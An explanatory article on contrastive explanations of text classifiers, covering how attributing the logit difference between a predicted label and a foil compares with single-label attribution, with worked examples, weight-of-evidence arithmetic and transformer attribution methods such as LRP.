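# Contrastive and non-contrastive explanations of text classifiers: explaining the logit difference between a predicted label and a foil

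## Text classifiers, word attribution and the question "why this label rather than that one?"

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a short biography "dentist", "surgeon" or "accountant". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks with many millions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a label directly from the parameters. Researchers therefore compute explanations, often as a score for each word. A non-contrastive explanation aims to show which words made the classifier favour the predicted label, such as "dentist". A contrastive explanation aims to show which words made it favour that label over one chosen alternative, called the foil, such as "surgeon". The two sets of scores sometimes agree closely, but not always.

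### From a sentence to a label

The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers. An encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network, combines these vectors over many layers into a single vector $h$ that represents the whole text. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, is a common encoder.

The last step is simple arithmetic. As Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, set it out, the final layer is a matrix with one row of weights for each label. The logit of label $i$ is the dot product of that label's row $w_i$ with the text's vector:

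$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an invented example, a classifier gives logits of 5 for "dentist", 4 for "surgeon" and 0 for "accountant". Their exponentials are about 148, 55 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the classifier predicts "dentist". Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the label with the highest logit has the highest probability.

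Unlike the logits, the probabilities depend on one another. If the logit for "surgeon" rose from 4 to 6, the probability of "dentist" would fall from 0.73 to 0.27 while its logit stayed at 5. A word can therefore lower a label's probability without changing its logit, by raising the logit of another label. This is a good reason to explain logits rather than probabilities, and to include the other label explicitly in the explanation when it matters.

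### What an attribution method returns

An attribution method takes a classifier, a text and one chosen output of the classifier, and returns a number for each token. With most methods, a positive number means the token raised the output and a negative number means it lowered it; a few methods give only the size of the effect. The simplest method hides a word and measures how much the output changes. Others use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. Still others, such as Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), pass the output score back through the layers and divide it among the tokens.

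The person asking chooses which output to explain. With the same method, classifier and text, they can explain the logit for "dentist", which gives a non-contrastive explanation, or the logit for "dentist" minus the logit for "surgeon", which gives a contrastive one.

### Fact and foil

The idea that an explanation depends on an alternative comes from philosophy. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with a famine in India. An Indian peasant may blame drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government's failure to stock food. They can both be right because drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than other countries. On Lipton's account, an explanation of why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil) has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the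 case of Q.

Lipton clarifies his account by contrasting it with a rival one from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis required the explanation to be a cause of his going to Monash that would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, and the invitation from Monash qualified. But if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition without explaining his choice, because he would have had invitations from both. Lipton's account correctly rules out the invitation in this case. Similarly, a word that supports both labels equally does not explain why a classifier chose one over the other.

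Lipton concedes that his account works well only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries. It has more trouble explaining why the mercury in a single thermometer rose rather than fell. Classification resembles the thermometer case because there is one text and one prediction, but the classifier also computes a logit for the foil from that text, so we can inspect the evidence for the foil. Lipton also leaves open what to say when several differences favor opposite outcomes. Attribution handles this by scoring the words for and against the prediction on one numerical scale.

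A foil helps focus an explanation on what went wrong. Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete account of the causes would include many that also keep the engine running, so it would be little help to an owner trying to repair the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally points much closer to the fault. Similarly, a developer with a misclassified text would find it more useful to know why the classifier chose that label rather than the correct one.

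Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought this work to computing. It surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and presents four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know, the first being that explanations are contrastive. In one of his examples, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either. Miller also adopts Lipton's point that contrastive answers need less information. Six legs are enough to explain why an image was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider", whereas a full explanation of "beetle" would also have to mention eyes, wings and stingers.

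People seldom state their foil, and philosophers disagree about whether there always is one. Miller reports that most authors in the area think there is, but that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that some questions are about a plain fact, and that the asker is curious how the fact fits into the world and wants the whole causal chain. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews the arguments. The case for a universal foil is that why-questions are ambiguous without one. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" could mean green rather than yellow, or burning rather than not burning, and these need different answers. The objection is that someone may simply want to know what produces a green flame. One reply is that this person is asking why there is a green flame rather than no green flame. Shan finds this reply ad hoc, which seems right because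 a contrast with mere absence rules nothing out. Shan credits Gijsbers with a third view, that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full non-contrastive one and the dispute is largely about words. Lipton claims only that "many" why-questions are contrastive.

For classifiers, the dispute has little bearing on the computation. An attribution method can explain the logit for "dentist" without a foil. However, Jacovi and colleagues warn that readers tend to assume a foil even when the explanation states none, and that they may assume the wrong one.

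In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people guess which foil an asker has in mind. They open with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is", when the asker had wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all. In the experiment, 200 people read 15 short vignettes. One group chose which of three foils the asker had in mind, while the other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead tracked the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. The result shows that the guess depends on context, which a list of word scores does not supply. It does not show that every asker has a foil in mind, because the first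 group had to pick one. Four language models, none newer than 2025, did the same task. The best model's favourite foil matched the human favourite in 12 of the 15 vignettes, and the worst model's matched in 5.

### One biography, three questions

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the effect of the foil with a real biography of a dentist. In four short sentences it mentions 25 years of experience, a doctor's title, an affiliation with a medical center, specialties that include "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery", and the fact that he speaks English. They put three questions to it: why is he a dentist, why a dentist rather than an accountant, and why a dentist rather than a surgeon? An ordinary reader might sort the words like this:

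| Words | Dentist, no foil | Rather than an accountant | Rather than a surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years of experience | weak support | drops out | drops out |
| Dr., Medical Center | support | support | drops out |
| Surgery | support | support | counts against |
| Oral, Maxillofacial | strong support | strong support | strong support |
| speaks English | little or none | drops out | drops out |

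Mentioning long experience fits any profession, so it can raise the logit for "dentist" without explaining why the label is not "accountant". The medical words separate a dentist from an accountant but not from a surgeon. The "surgery" row shows the effect of the foil most clearly, since the word is evidence for the label in one column and against it in another. With a foil as remote as "accountant", the contrastive explanation stays close to the non-contrastive one because the two professions share so little vocabulary.

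The same reasoning applies to a hiring example from the paper. A candidate's job application is one of the causes of her being hired, but it doesn't explain why the firm hired her rather than turned her down, because she would have applied in either case. If the foil is another candidate with the same degree, the degree doesn't explain the choice either.

The table is a guess at how a sensible reader would weigh the words. A trained classifier may weigh them quite differently. For instance, it could rely on "speaks English" if that phrase was common in the dentist biographies in its training data.

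### Edited inputs and reference inputs

Two other kinds of comparison are easy to confuse with the contrast between labels. The first is the counterfactual explanation, which changes the text until the classifier gives another label. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) describes a system that does this. A separate language model learns to fill in blanked-out parts of a text to suit a given label. The system then blanks out different amounts of the original text and keeps a small edit that makes the classifier switch. In one glowing film review, changing the closing score from 7/10 to 4/10 changed the label from "positive" to "negative", although all the praise stayed.

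On 5,000 film reviews, the method always found an edit that switched the label, changing about 17% of the words on average. Each edit is only one of many that would switch the label. In a comparison on 76 reviews, the edits covered only about 30% of the words that human editors had changed to reverse the same reviews. The edits also don't measure how much the unchanged words contributed. Attribution scores every word of the unedited text, but it does not guarantee that removing the top-scoring words would change the label.

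The terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" are easily confused. Ross and colleagues call their edits "contrastive", while noting that not every contrastive explanation is counterfactual. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), who work in formal logic, distinguish three questions: what in the input guarantees the decision, what smallest change to the input would reverse it, and why the answer is P but not Q. To answer the third, they look for the causes of both P and Q and set aside what the two have in common. For example, "cannot fly" doesn't help explain why one animal is a cat and another a dog, because it is true of both. Here "contrastive" always refers to two labels and "counterfactual" to a changed input.

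The other comparison, built into some attribution methods, is between the actual text and a reference input. Integrated Gradients, for example, measures how an output changes as the input moves from a reference, often a blank one, to the actual text. Methods based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among the players who produced it, likewise require a decision about what the input looks like when a word is absent. Because the reference is an input and the foil is a label, an explanation can use both. It can, for example, attribute to each word a share of the change in the logit difference between "dentist" and "surgeon" from a blank input to the actual text. The choice of reference still affects the scores, and Jacovi and colleagues report the criticism that the comparison implicit in Shapley-based methods can be unintuitive to readers.

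### Faithful and plausible

A list of important words can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. It is faithful if it reflects what the classifier relied on, or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) puts it, if it accurately represents the model's true reasoning process. It is plausible if it agrees with what people would mark. For the film review with the score of 7/10, an explanation that marked the praise would look right to most people but miss what tipped the prediction. Marking "7/10" would be more faithful, though it would look odd.

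Researchers usually measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people to mark the words that justify a label, called a rationale, and measuring their overlap with the words the explanation highlights. A high overlap is not evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier can predict the right label from features that no person would give as a reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg examined a problem with faithfulness in systems where one component selects some words and another predicts the label from those words alone. The field had accepted the selected words as faithful by construction. Yet the selector could pass on its decision through the pattern of selected positions, whatever the words meant. To test this, they trained another model that saw only the positions. For one system, it recovered the decision on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stress that this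 does not prove the predictor used the pattern, only that nothing prevented it. An explanation considered faithful by construction may therefore still mislead a reader who takes the selected words as the evidence.

### Three datasets

Much of the evidence comparing contrastive and non-contrastive explanations comes from *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, by Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023). They also tested whether people explain contrastively when they mark words in biographies. Three of their four datasets are most relevant here.

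SST2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences and phrases from film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative".

DynaSent is a harder sentiment dataset. It contains review sentences that were difficult for existing classifiers and sentences that crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier. The full dataset has a "neutral" label besides "positive" and "negative".

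BIOS contains short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's occupation and a binary gender. The task is to predict the occupation from the text. Jacovi and colleagues used 27 of the 28 occupations, leaving out "model" because its annotations were inconsistent. Their RoBERTa classifier labelled 87.5% of the test biographies correctly. Each predicted label in their version of BIOS has 26 possible foils, compared with one in SST2. Some foils are close to the predicted label, as "surgeon" is to "physician", and others are far from it, as "dj" is from "attorney".

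## What the logit difference measures

A contrastive explanation divides one number among the words of a text. For a text $x$, a predicted label $l$ and a foil $f$, Eberle and colleagues define that number as

$$y_l(x) - y_f(x)$$

where $y_l(x)$ is the logit that the classifier gives label $l$ for this text (the $z_l$ of the softmax formula). The difference has a plain meaning in terms of probabilities. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total $S$, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

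$$\log\frac{p_l}{p_f} = \log\frac{e^{y_l(x)}/S}{e^{y_f(x)}/S} = y_l(x) - y_f(x)$$

The logit difference is the log odds of the predicted label against the foil. At a difference of 0, the classifier gives the two labels equal probability. At 0.7 the predicted label is about twice as probable as the foil, and at 2.3 about ten times as probable. Since the predicted label has the highest logit, the difference is positive for every foil, barring ties, and smallest for the label with the second-highest logit.

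The odds between two labels depend only on the logits of those two labels. In the earlier dentist example, the logits for "dentist" and "surgeon" differ by 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1. If the logit for "accountant" rose from 0 to 5, the probability of "dentist" would fall from 0.73 to 0.42 and that of "surgeon" from 0.27 to 0.16, but the odds between them would stay the same. This also holds for models that answer by generating a word, such as T5, one of the models that Eberle and colleagues tested. They take the logits of the two label words, and the rest of the vocabulary does not affect the odds between them. Other labels do influence the two logits during training, because the classifier learns to tell all the labels apart at once.

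### Evidence and base rates

A classifier can favour "nurse" over "physician" because of the words in a biography, or because it saw more nurses than physicians in training. The logit difference combines these two influences. Statisticians have a quantity that separates them, the weight of evidence, which I. J. Good popularised from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea back to Charles Peirce in 1878 and apply it to machine learning. The weight of evidence $e$ in favour of a hypothesis $h$ and against an alternative $h'$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under $h$ than under $h'$. Bayes' rule connects it to the odds before and after seeing the evidence:

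$$\text{posterior log odds} = \text{prior log odds} + \text{weight of evidence}$$

Here the prior log odds are $\log P(h) - \log P(h')$, and the posterior log odds are the same quantity once $e$ is known.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a patient with a fever. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, its weight of evidence for flu is log 2, or about 0.7, however rare flu is. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the fever raises the odds of flu to 1 to 10, so the patient probably still does not have it.

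The logit difference corresponds to the left side of this equation. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that an ideal classifier trained in the usual way gives each label a probability proportional to the probability of the text under that label multiplied by the label's frequency in the training data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each logit contains the log of the label's training frequency. A correction known as logit adjustment subtracts this term.

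Suppose the training data held four physicians for every nurse. The prior log odds of nurse against physician are then −1.4, so a logit difference of 2.5 implies a weight of evidence of 3.9. If the same classifier were used at a hospital with equal numbers of each, its logits would need a correction. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) adds to each logit the log of the ratio of its class's new frequency to the old one. Here that raises the difference from 2.5 to 3.9, although the biography is unchanged.

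For a real classifier, the subtraction is only approximate. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the base rates a network effectively learns can differ from the label frequencies in its training data, and that the network's predictions give a better estimate of those base rates.

Dividing the evidence among single words is also difficult. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that subtracting the prior log odds from the two-label score gives the weight of evidence of the whole input. But a feature's contribution to the score equals its own weight of evidence only under an added assumption, such as that the features are independent once the label is known. Words in a biography are not independent in this way. "Registered" and "nurse" tend to occur together, so whichever is counted second adds less evidence, and each word's share depends on the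 order.

The classifier's odds may also be wrong. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions a model's score must meet to count as a weight of evidence. For example, if a model estimates that a biography's words favour nurse over physician by ten to one, leaving base rates aside, that score should be ten times as common among real nurses as among real physicians. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they often fail such tests. An explanation can still be faithful when the classifier's odds are wrong, because those are the odds it has to account for. But the error matters to readers who treat a word's score as a fact about nurses.

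Base rates (prior probabilities) are hard for readers too. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used an explanation tool based on weight of evidence. Seven struggled with base rates in the tutorial, although participants spent an average of a third of their tutorial time on them. They could still answer questions that depended on base rates, perhaps because the tool displayed them. An earlier paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), recommended showing base rates separately from the evidence. In its example, a classifier labelled a breast tumour malignant because the concavity and compactness of the cells counted strongly in favour, although the base rate, the radius and the area all counted slightly against.

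Few researchers have taken up the approach. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, list only a handful of earlier uses in explainable AI. They use it differently, to weigh hypotheses about which features matter rather than hypotheses about the label. Most contrastive explanations of text classifiers divide up the whole logit difference, including the base rate.

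### A nurse, a physician and a psychologist

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, where each logit is the sum of one contribution per word. The example uses an invented classifier with three labels and a biography in which four words affect the logits. The last two columns show each word's contribution to the "nurse" logit minus its contribution to the foil's logit.

| Word | Nurse | Physician | Psychologist | Nurse minus physician | Nurse minus psychologist |
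|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patients | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| hospital | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| nursing | 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| she | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Logit or difference** | **5.3** | **2.8** | **1.4** | **2.5** | **3.9** |

The classifier predicts "nurse" with a probability of 0.91, against 0.07 for "physician" and 0.02 for "psychologist". The non-contrastive explanation ranks "patients" first, then "hospital", then "nursing". When the foil is "physician", "nursing" accounts for 2.2 of the logit difference of 2.5, and "patients" slightly reduces the difference. "Hospital" contributes nothing when the foil is "physician" but 1.3 when it is "psychologist", so its importance depends on the foil.

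Deleting words shows which column better predicts the classifier's behaviour. Deleting "patients" lowers the logit for "nurse" from 5.3 to 3.3, the largest drop from any single word. But the other two logits fall by similar amounts, so the probability of "nurse" barely changes, rising from 0.907 to 0.911. Deleting "nursing" lowers the logit for "nurse" less, to 3.9, but raises the logit for "physician" to 3.6, so the classifier only narrowly predicts "nurse".

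The word "she" makes up 8% of the logit for "nurse" and 20% of the difference between the "nurse" and "physician" logits. An auditor looking for gender bias could overlook it in the non-contrastive explanation, where three professional terms have much larger scores. The word makes up 5% of the difference when the foil is "psychologist", so that contrastive explanation would also make it easy to overlook.

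The table has no row for the base rate. If the training data held more physicians than nurses, this classifier could only represent that imbalance in its word scores. Many classifiers have a separate constant for each label, which can account for some of the base rate, but the word scores may still reflect part of it.

### Adding the same amount to every label

The ranking in the "nurse" column is also partly arbitrary. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows this with a linear classifier like this one. If we add 3 to the contribution of "hospital" for every label, it becomes 4.5 for "nurse", 4.5 for "physician" and 3.2 for "psychologist", and the three logits rise to 8.3, 5.8 and 4.4. The probabilities stay the same, for this biography and any other that mentions a hospital, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But "hospital" now has the highest score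 in the "nurse" column, more than twice that of "patients". Its scores in the contrastive columns are still 0 and 1.3.

Two classifiers can thus agree on every text and have different non-contrastive explanations. A non-contrastive explanation correctly describes a trained classifier's particular weights, but training does little to determine the part of those weights that all labels share. Each training step pushes the correct label's logit up and the others down, and these pushes sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the labels' final-layer weights at its random starting value.

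Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, discusses the same indeterminacy. Many sets of weights give the same probabilities, and the paper proposes using the one that assumes the least evidence overall. To get this set, we subtract each word's average weight across all labels from its weight for each label. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. In the nurse example, the subtraction leaves "nursing" at 1.4 and cuts "patients" from 2.0 to 0.07. The ranking is no longer arbitrary, but the explanation is now contrastive because it compares "nurse" with the average label.

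Researchers studying image classifiers have restated this algebra several times since 2025. Their explanations are usually heatmaps, called class activation maps, which score regions of a picture as attribution scores words. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding a constant to one feature's weight for every label can brighten or dim a heatmap without changing any probability. Subtracting a large enough constant makes a positive score negative. In the nurse example, subtracting 3 from the weight of "hospital" for every label would change its score for "nurse" to −1.5, making it look like evidence against the label.

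Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a version for whole heatmaps. They start from a method whose heatmap for each label adds up exactly to that label's logit. Any pattern whatever, added to the heatmaps of all labels, leaves the prediction unchanged. Subtracting one label's heatmap from another's removes the added pattern, and they call the results ContrastiveCAMs. They also show that the differences are enough to recover the probabilities:

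$$p_l = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(y_l(x) - y_k(x))}}$$

For the nurse this gives $1/(1 + e^{-2.5} + e^{-3.9})$, or 0.91, as before. An explanation that covers the differences from every other label keeps everything that affects the probabilities, but an explanation with a single foil covers only one of those differences.

The indeterminacy also allows deliberate manipulation. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) retrained image classifiers so that their heatmaps pointed to the edges of the picture while their accuracy was maintained. They propose heatmaps of logit differences as a defence and report that versions using the average of the other labels' logits resist the manipulation much better. This is a harder test than the one in the shift argument, because retraining alters the whole network, not just the part of the weights that all labels share.

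Oh and Noh instead add a second output layer to the classifier and train it to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label. Each prediction depends only on that label's score, so adding the same amount to every score would change the predictions. In most of their tests on bird and car pictures, the resulting heatmaps were better at picking out regions that preserve the label's score. But the heatmap describes the added layer, while the original softmax layer still determines the predicted label. The heatmap is therefore a good guide to where the picture shows a certain bird, but a less direct guide to why the classifier chose that bird over another.

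### Support for the label and suppression of the foil

A word can earn a positive contrastive score by raising the predicted label's logit or by lowering the foil's. In the nurse example, "nursing" does both, adding 1.4 to "nurse" and taking 0.8 from "physician". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, separate the two effects. They write each score as a sum,

$$C_i = P_i + Q_i$$

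where $P_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to the predicted label's logit and $Q_i$ is what it takes away from the foil's. For "nursing" against "physician", $P$ is 1.4, $Q$ is 0.8 and the score is 2.2.

The split distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Shared evidence raises both logits by similar amounts, as "hospital" does for "nurse" and "physician" ($P = 1.5$, $Q = -1.5$). One-sided evidence acts almost entirely on one logit. Opposed evidence raises one logit and lowers the other, as "nursing" does. A word's category can change with the foil. For example, "hospital" becomes one-sided evidence when the foil is "psychologist" ($P = 1.5$, $Q = -0.2$).

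Visser and colleagues apply this to an image classifier with 1,000 labels. For each label, they extract ten recurring visual patterns, which they call concepts, from the activations near the end of the network. They use Integrated Gradients to attribute the logit difference to these concepts rather than to single pixels, with the absence of all concepts as the reference input.

Visser and colleagues' main example is a beagle, with the English foxhound as the foil. The two breeds look alike, and the classifier often confuses them. Several of the concepts that matter most for "beagle" also raise the logit for "English foxhound", so their effects on the logit difference largely cancel. One concept that a standard importance ranking would present as evidence for "beagle" strongly favours the foxhound. When the foil is the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier seldom confuses with the beagle,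 more of the same ten concepts favour the beagle, because they raise its logit and barely raise, or even lower, the ridgeback's. Visser and colleagues suggest that the classifier mixes up beagles and foxhounds partly because few concepts distinguish them.

The scores were checked by deleting concepts from the network's activations and measuring how the logit difference changed. Across 202 pairs of labels, deleting the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking moved the difference further in the predicted direction than deleting two random concepts or the top two from a standard ranking for the predicted label. The advantage over the standard ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the foil.

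This is good evidence that the contrastive ranking works, but the comparison with the standard ranking is somewhat uneven. The test measures changes in the logit difference, which is the quantity the contrastive scores divide up. The standard method, on which the contrastive scores build, also gives no negative scores, so it cannot identify concepts that favour the foil. Extracting the concepts also loses some information, and Visser and colleagues advise relying on the order and sign of the scores more than on their exact size.

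Another test shows that a concept with a high contrastive score is not necessarily specific to the pair. The test compared how deleting the top two contrastive concepts affected the chosen pair and broader distinctions, such as dogs against everything else. For the beagle and the foxhound, the deletion also affected the classifier's evidence that the animal was a dog. The effect was more specific to the pair when the foil was more distant, and this pattern held across 12 predicted labels.

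Unlike the logit difference, $P$ and $Q$ change when a word's contribution to every label's logit shifts by the same amount. If the contribution of "nursing" rose by 1 for every label, no prediction would change, but its $P$ against "physician" would go from 1.4 to 2.4 and its $Q$ from 0.8 to −0.2. The total would still be 2.2, but the word would change from opposed evidence to one-sided evidence. The categories therefore depend on the particular set of weights, and two classifiers with identical predictions can differ in them. They are easiest to interpret after subtracting the average across labels, as Denœux does, because "raises the logit" then means "raises it more than for the average label".

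### What the difference hides

The logit difference does not show how strongly the text supports either label on its own. A difference of 2.5 can come from logits of 5.3 and 2.8, or from logits of 0.3 and −2.2. It can also be computed for a chef's biography, where both "nurse" and "physician" are poor labels. Someone who sees only the words that favour "nurse" over "physician" therefore cannot tell whether the text is about medicine. In the nurse example, "patients" and "hospital" are the strongest evidence that the person works in health care, and together they contribute −0.2 to the explanation with "physician" as the foil.

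The total can also hide a conflict between words. If one word adds 3 to the difference and another subtracts 3, the sum is zero, the same as for a text with no relevant words. In a two-label classifier, both cases give a probability of 0.5. Denœux focuses on this distinction and reinterprets the classifier's weights to capture it, using Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows part of a person's belief to remain uncommitted.

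The demonstration uses medical data on 462 South African men, of whom 160 had had a heart attack. The classifier uses only age and LDL cholesterol. An age above about 50 or an LDL level above about 6.9 counts as evidence for a heart attack. A man close to both thresholds gets a probability near 0.5 because both values are weak evidence. A young man with very high cholesterol can get a similar probability because his age is evidence against a heart attack and his cholesterol is evidence for one.

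Denœux then allowed the classifier to answer "either" when the evidence did not clearly favour one label, which it did for 42% of the men. Wrong answers fell from 31% of all cases to 12%. Guessing at random on the undecided cases would have raised the error rate to only 33%, so the ordinary classifier's forced choices on those men were barely better than chance.

Word scores keep some information that is lost in the total logit difference. Scores of +3 for one word and −3 for another show conflicting evidence, whereas scores of zero for every word suggest that nothing in the text separates the labels. Shared evidence is harder to recover, because a word that raises both logits by 3 gets a contrastive score of zero, the same as a word that has no effect on either logit. A reader needs the separate scores for each label to tell these two words apart.

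## Computing word scores for one label and for a pair

In the nurse example, each word's contribution came directly from the weights because the classifier was linear. RoBERTa and the other models in this literature are transformers, networks that mix the tokens' vectors in every layer. By the last layer, no part of the text's vector depends on only one word, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing the logit among the words. Different rules can give the same word quite different scores.

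In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) made contrastive versions of three common methods: the gradient norm, Gradient × Input and input erasure. Eberle and colleagues used the two gradient methods and a contrastive version of LRP.

### Gradients and erasure

Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$. The gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to that vector,

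$$g_l(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, y_l(x)$$

has one entry for each coordinate of the vector, which is the rate at which the logit rises as that coordinate increases. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of these entries (the L1 norm) to get a single score. Its contrastive form does the same with the gradient of the logit difference:

$$S(x_i) = \lVert g_l(x_i) \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad S^*(x_i) = \lVert g_l(x_i) - g_f(x_i) \rVert_1$$

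These scores measure sensitivity but have no sign, so a word that favours "nurse" over "physician" can get the same score as one that favours "physician".

Gradient × Input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the token's vector and adds up the products:

$$S(x_i) = g_l(x_i) \cdot x_i \qquad\qquad S^*(x_i) = \big(g_l(x_i) - g_f(x_i)\big) \cdot x_i$$

The result can be positive or negative. For a linear classifier, it reproduces the columns of the nurse table exactly. For a transformer, it estimates how much the logit would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The slope usually changes, so the estimate can be far off.

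Input erasure measures the change directly. It runs the classifier on the full text $x$ and again on $x_{\neg i}$, the text without token $i$:

$$S(x_i) = y_l(x) - y_l(x_{\neg i})$$

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[y_l(x) - y_l(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[y_f(x) - y_f(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

For a linear classifier, this too reproduces the columns of the nurse table.

Erasure needs an extra run of the classifier for every token, whereas a gradient method needs one backward pass for the whole text. A token can also be erased in several ways. Yin and Neubig set its vector to zero, while *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) describes removing it from the text. Either way, the change in the classifier's output may be partly due to the altered text being unusual. Erasing one token at a time also misses redundant evidence. If a biography contains both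 "nursing" and "RN" and either would be enough for the classifier, erasing one changes little, so both words get scores near zero.

### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in transformers

LRP starts from a logit and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. The amount that reaches a unit is its relevance. In a linear layer, unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where the $a_i$ are the values of the units below, the $w_{ij}$ are weights and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. Each unit below receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

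$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Suppose a unit has the value 4, made up of 5 from one input and −1 from another. If the unit receives a relevance of 8, it passes 10 to the first input and −2 to the second. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The relevance in each layer should add up to the logit, a property called conservation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that this holds exactly only if all the biases are zero, because each bias takes a share of the relevance that never reaches the words. The word scores therefore leave out the part of the base rate contained in the final layer's biases.

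Transformers have two components that this rule does not cover. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) first worked out what happens if we simply apply Gradient × Input to them.

One of them is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. If all the inputs double, the standard deviation doubles too, and the output hardly changes. The Gradient × Input scores of the inputs add up to the rate at which the output changes when all inputs grow in proportion, so their sum is close to zero. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that survives the layer is

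$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives. The individual scores can still be large, but they cancel, so they are not shares of the logit.

The other component is the attention head, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of all the tokens' vectors, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The head computes the weights $p_{ij}$ from the tokens, so each token affects the output both through its own vector and through the weights. Ali and colleagues show that the effect through the weights generally breaks conservation as well, so some heads can count for too much or too little in the explanation.

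They solve this by treating the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and layer normalisation's rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention and layer normalisation then become linear for the text in question, so the ordinary LRP rule applies. In code, this takes a few lines that block the gradient at those points, followed by standard Gradient × Input. The prediction does not change. Eberle and colleagues use the same approach.

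Holding the rescaling factor constant appears to matter more than holding the attention weights constant. In a test on SST2, Ali and colleagues started with a blanked-out sentence, restored its words from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct label's probability. Plain Gradient × Input scored 0.847, and a random order scored 0.664. Holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, holding only the rescaling factor constant gave 0.907, and holding both constant gave 0.908.

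When attention weights are held constant, a word gets no credit for directing attention to other words. The literature often calls this version CP-LRP. A later variant, AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the vectors they multiply, then passes the weights' half on to the tokens that determined them.

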